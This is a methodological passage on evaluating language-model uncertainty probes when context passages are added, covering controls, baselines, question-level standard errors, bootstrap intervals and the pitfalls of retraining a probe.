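The easiest way to keep copied answers from affecting the probe is to read the last token of the question, as Kossen and colleagues did with some of their probes.

If the probe has to read the end of the answer, the researcher can feed the model the same answer after all five prompts and read the hidden state there. The answer's wording then can't explain a difference between conditions. This control is incomplete because the answer still matches text in some passages and not in others. A supplied answer is also an unnatural input for a probe trained on answers the model chose itself.

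Another control keeps the right answer in the passage but uses it to state a different fact. If the question asks for a birth year and the answer is 1847, the biography could leave out the date of birth and say that the village church burned down in 1847. If a correctness probe's uncertainty falls as far as it does with the supporting passage, while the model's error rate stays high, the probe is probably responding to the repeated text.

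### Long prompts

A probe trained on twenty-token questions may behave unpredictably when a thousand-token passage comes before the question. Short passages reduce this risk, and testing two or three lengths shows whether the results depend on length. Comparing AUROC with calibration within a condition helps distinguish a uniform shift in the probe's outputs from a loss of signal.

Length can affect the model too. In *KScope*'s analysis, the length of a passage was regularly among the best predictors of whether it led the model to answer consistently and correctly. Nguyen and colleagues added ten random documents to the ten that a search had returned. Accuracy and certainty fell sharply on two datasets for most of the search methods, but changed little on a third, where the model already did well. When unrelated text makes the model less accurate, a probe should show more uncertainty, and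 that increase is not a false alarm.

The mean absolute change also needs a baseline, because it is above zero whenever the output changes at all. Two paraphrases of the bare question can provide one. If their outputs differ by 0.06 on average and adding the unrelated passage changes the output by 0.07, the passage has added very little. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar check by comparing two samples from the same model, where any apparent difference must be noise.

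### Counting questions instead of prompts

Two hundred questions in five conditions give 1,000 prompts and, with ten samples each, 10,000 answers. There are still only 200 independent questions. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that standard errors that allow for repeated sampling of the same question can be more than three times the usual ones. (A standard error measures how much an average would vary if the researcher repeated the study.)

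The remedy is to calculate each difference within a question, then average over questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the same for comparisons between two models. If the content effect has a standard deviation of 0.3 across 200 questions, its standard error is 0.3/√200, or about 0.021, and the 95% interval is about 0.04 either side of the average. That interval is easily narrow enough to separate 0.40 from 0.03. Counting five paraphrases of each question as independent would shrink it to 0.02 either side, even though the number of questions hasn't changed.

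For AUROC and the slope, the researcher can draw 200 questions at random with replacement, keep all versions of each one, and recalculate the measure. Repeating this 10,000 times and taking the middle 95% of the results gives an interval. If many questions share a template or a passage, drawing whole groups of related questions is safer. Mishra and colleagues kept the versions of each physics problem together, but 71% of their held-out problems still fell in the same group of templates as a training problem.

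More samples per prompt also help, but they can't make up for having too few questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of 4 percentage points for a paired comparison of two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Averaging over repeated answers lowers it to 1 to 2 points.

To claim that a probe did not change, the researcher should decide in advance how small a change is negligible, for example 0.05 in either direction, and check that the whole interval estimate lies within that range. A nonsignificant result is not enough, because a small study can produce one by being imprecise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets such limits in advance.

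### Training the probe on passages

If a frozen probe does badly, retraining it on prompts with passages may well improve it, but can also make the test much easier to pass. Suppose the training set contains every question both without a passage and with a supporting one, and that entropy is high on 80% of the prompts without a passage and 30% of those with one. A probe that detects only whether there is a passage would have an AUROC of 0.75 on this mixture. Its output would also fall whenever a passage appeared, because it had learned to associate passages with lower entropy.

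Zhang and colleagues observed a related problem when they trained language models to answer or decline depending on the passage. If the examples of answering and declining came from different sources, the models could learn to recognise the source instead of checking whether the passage was sufficient.

A retrained probe should be trained on supporting and answer-removed versions of the same questions, with labels from fresh samples for each version. All versions of a question should stay together in either the training set or the test set. Even then, the probe could do well on the same kinds of passage by detecting traces of the researcher's edits. A harder test uses a form of context not used in training, such as a table or a message from the user, and compares the results with those of the original frozen probe.
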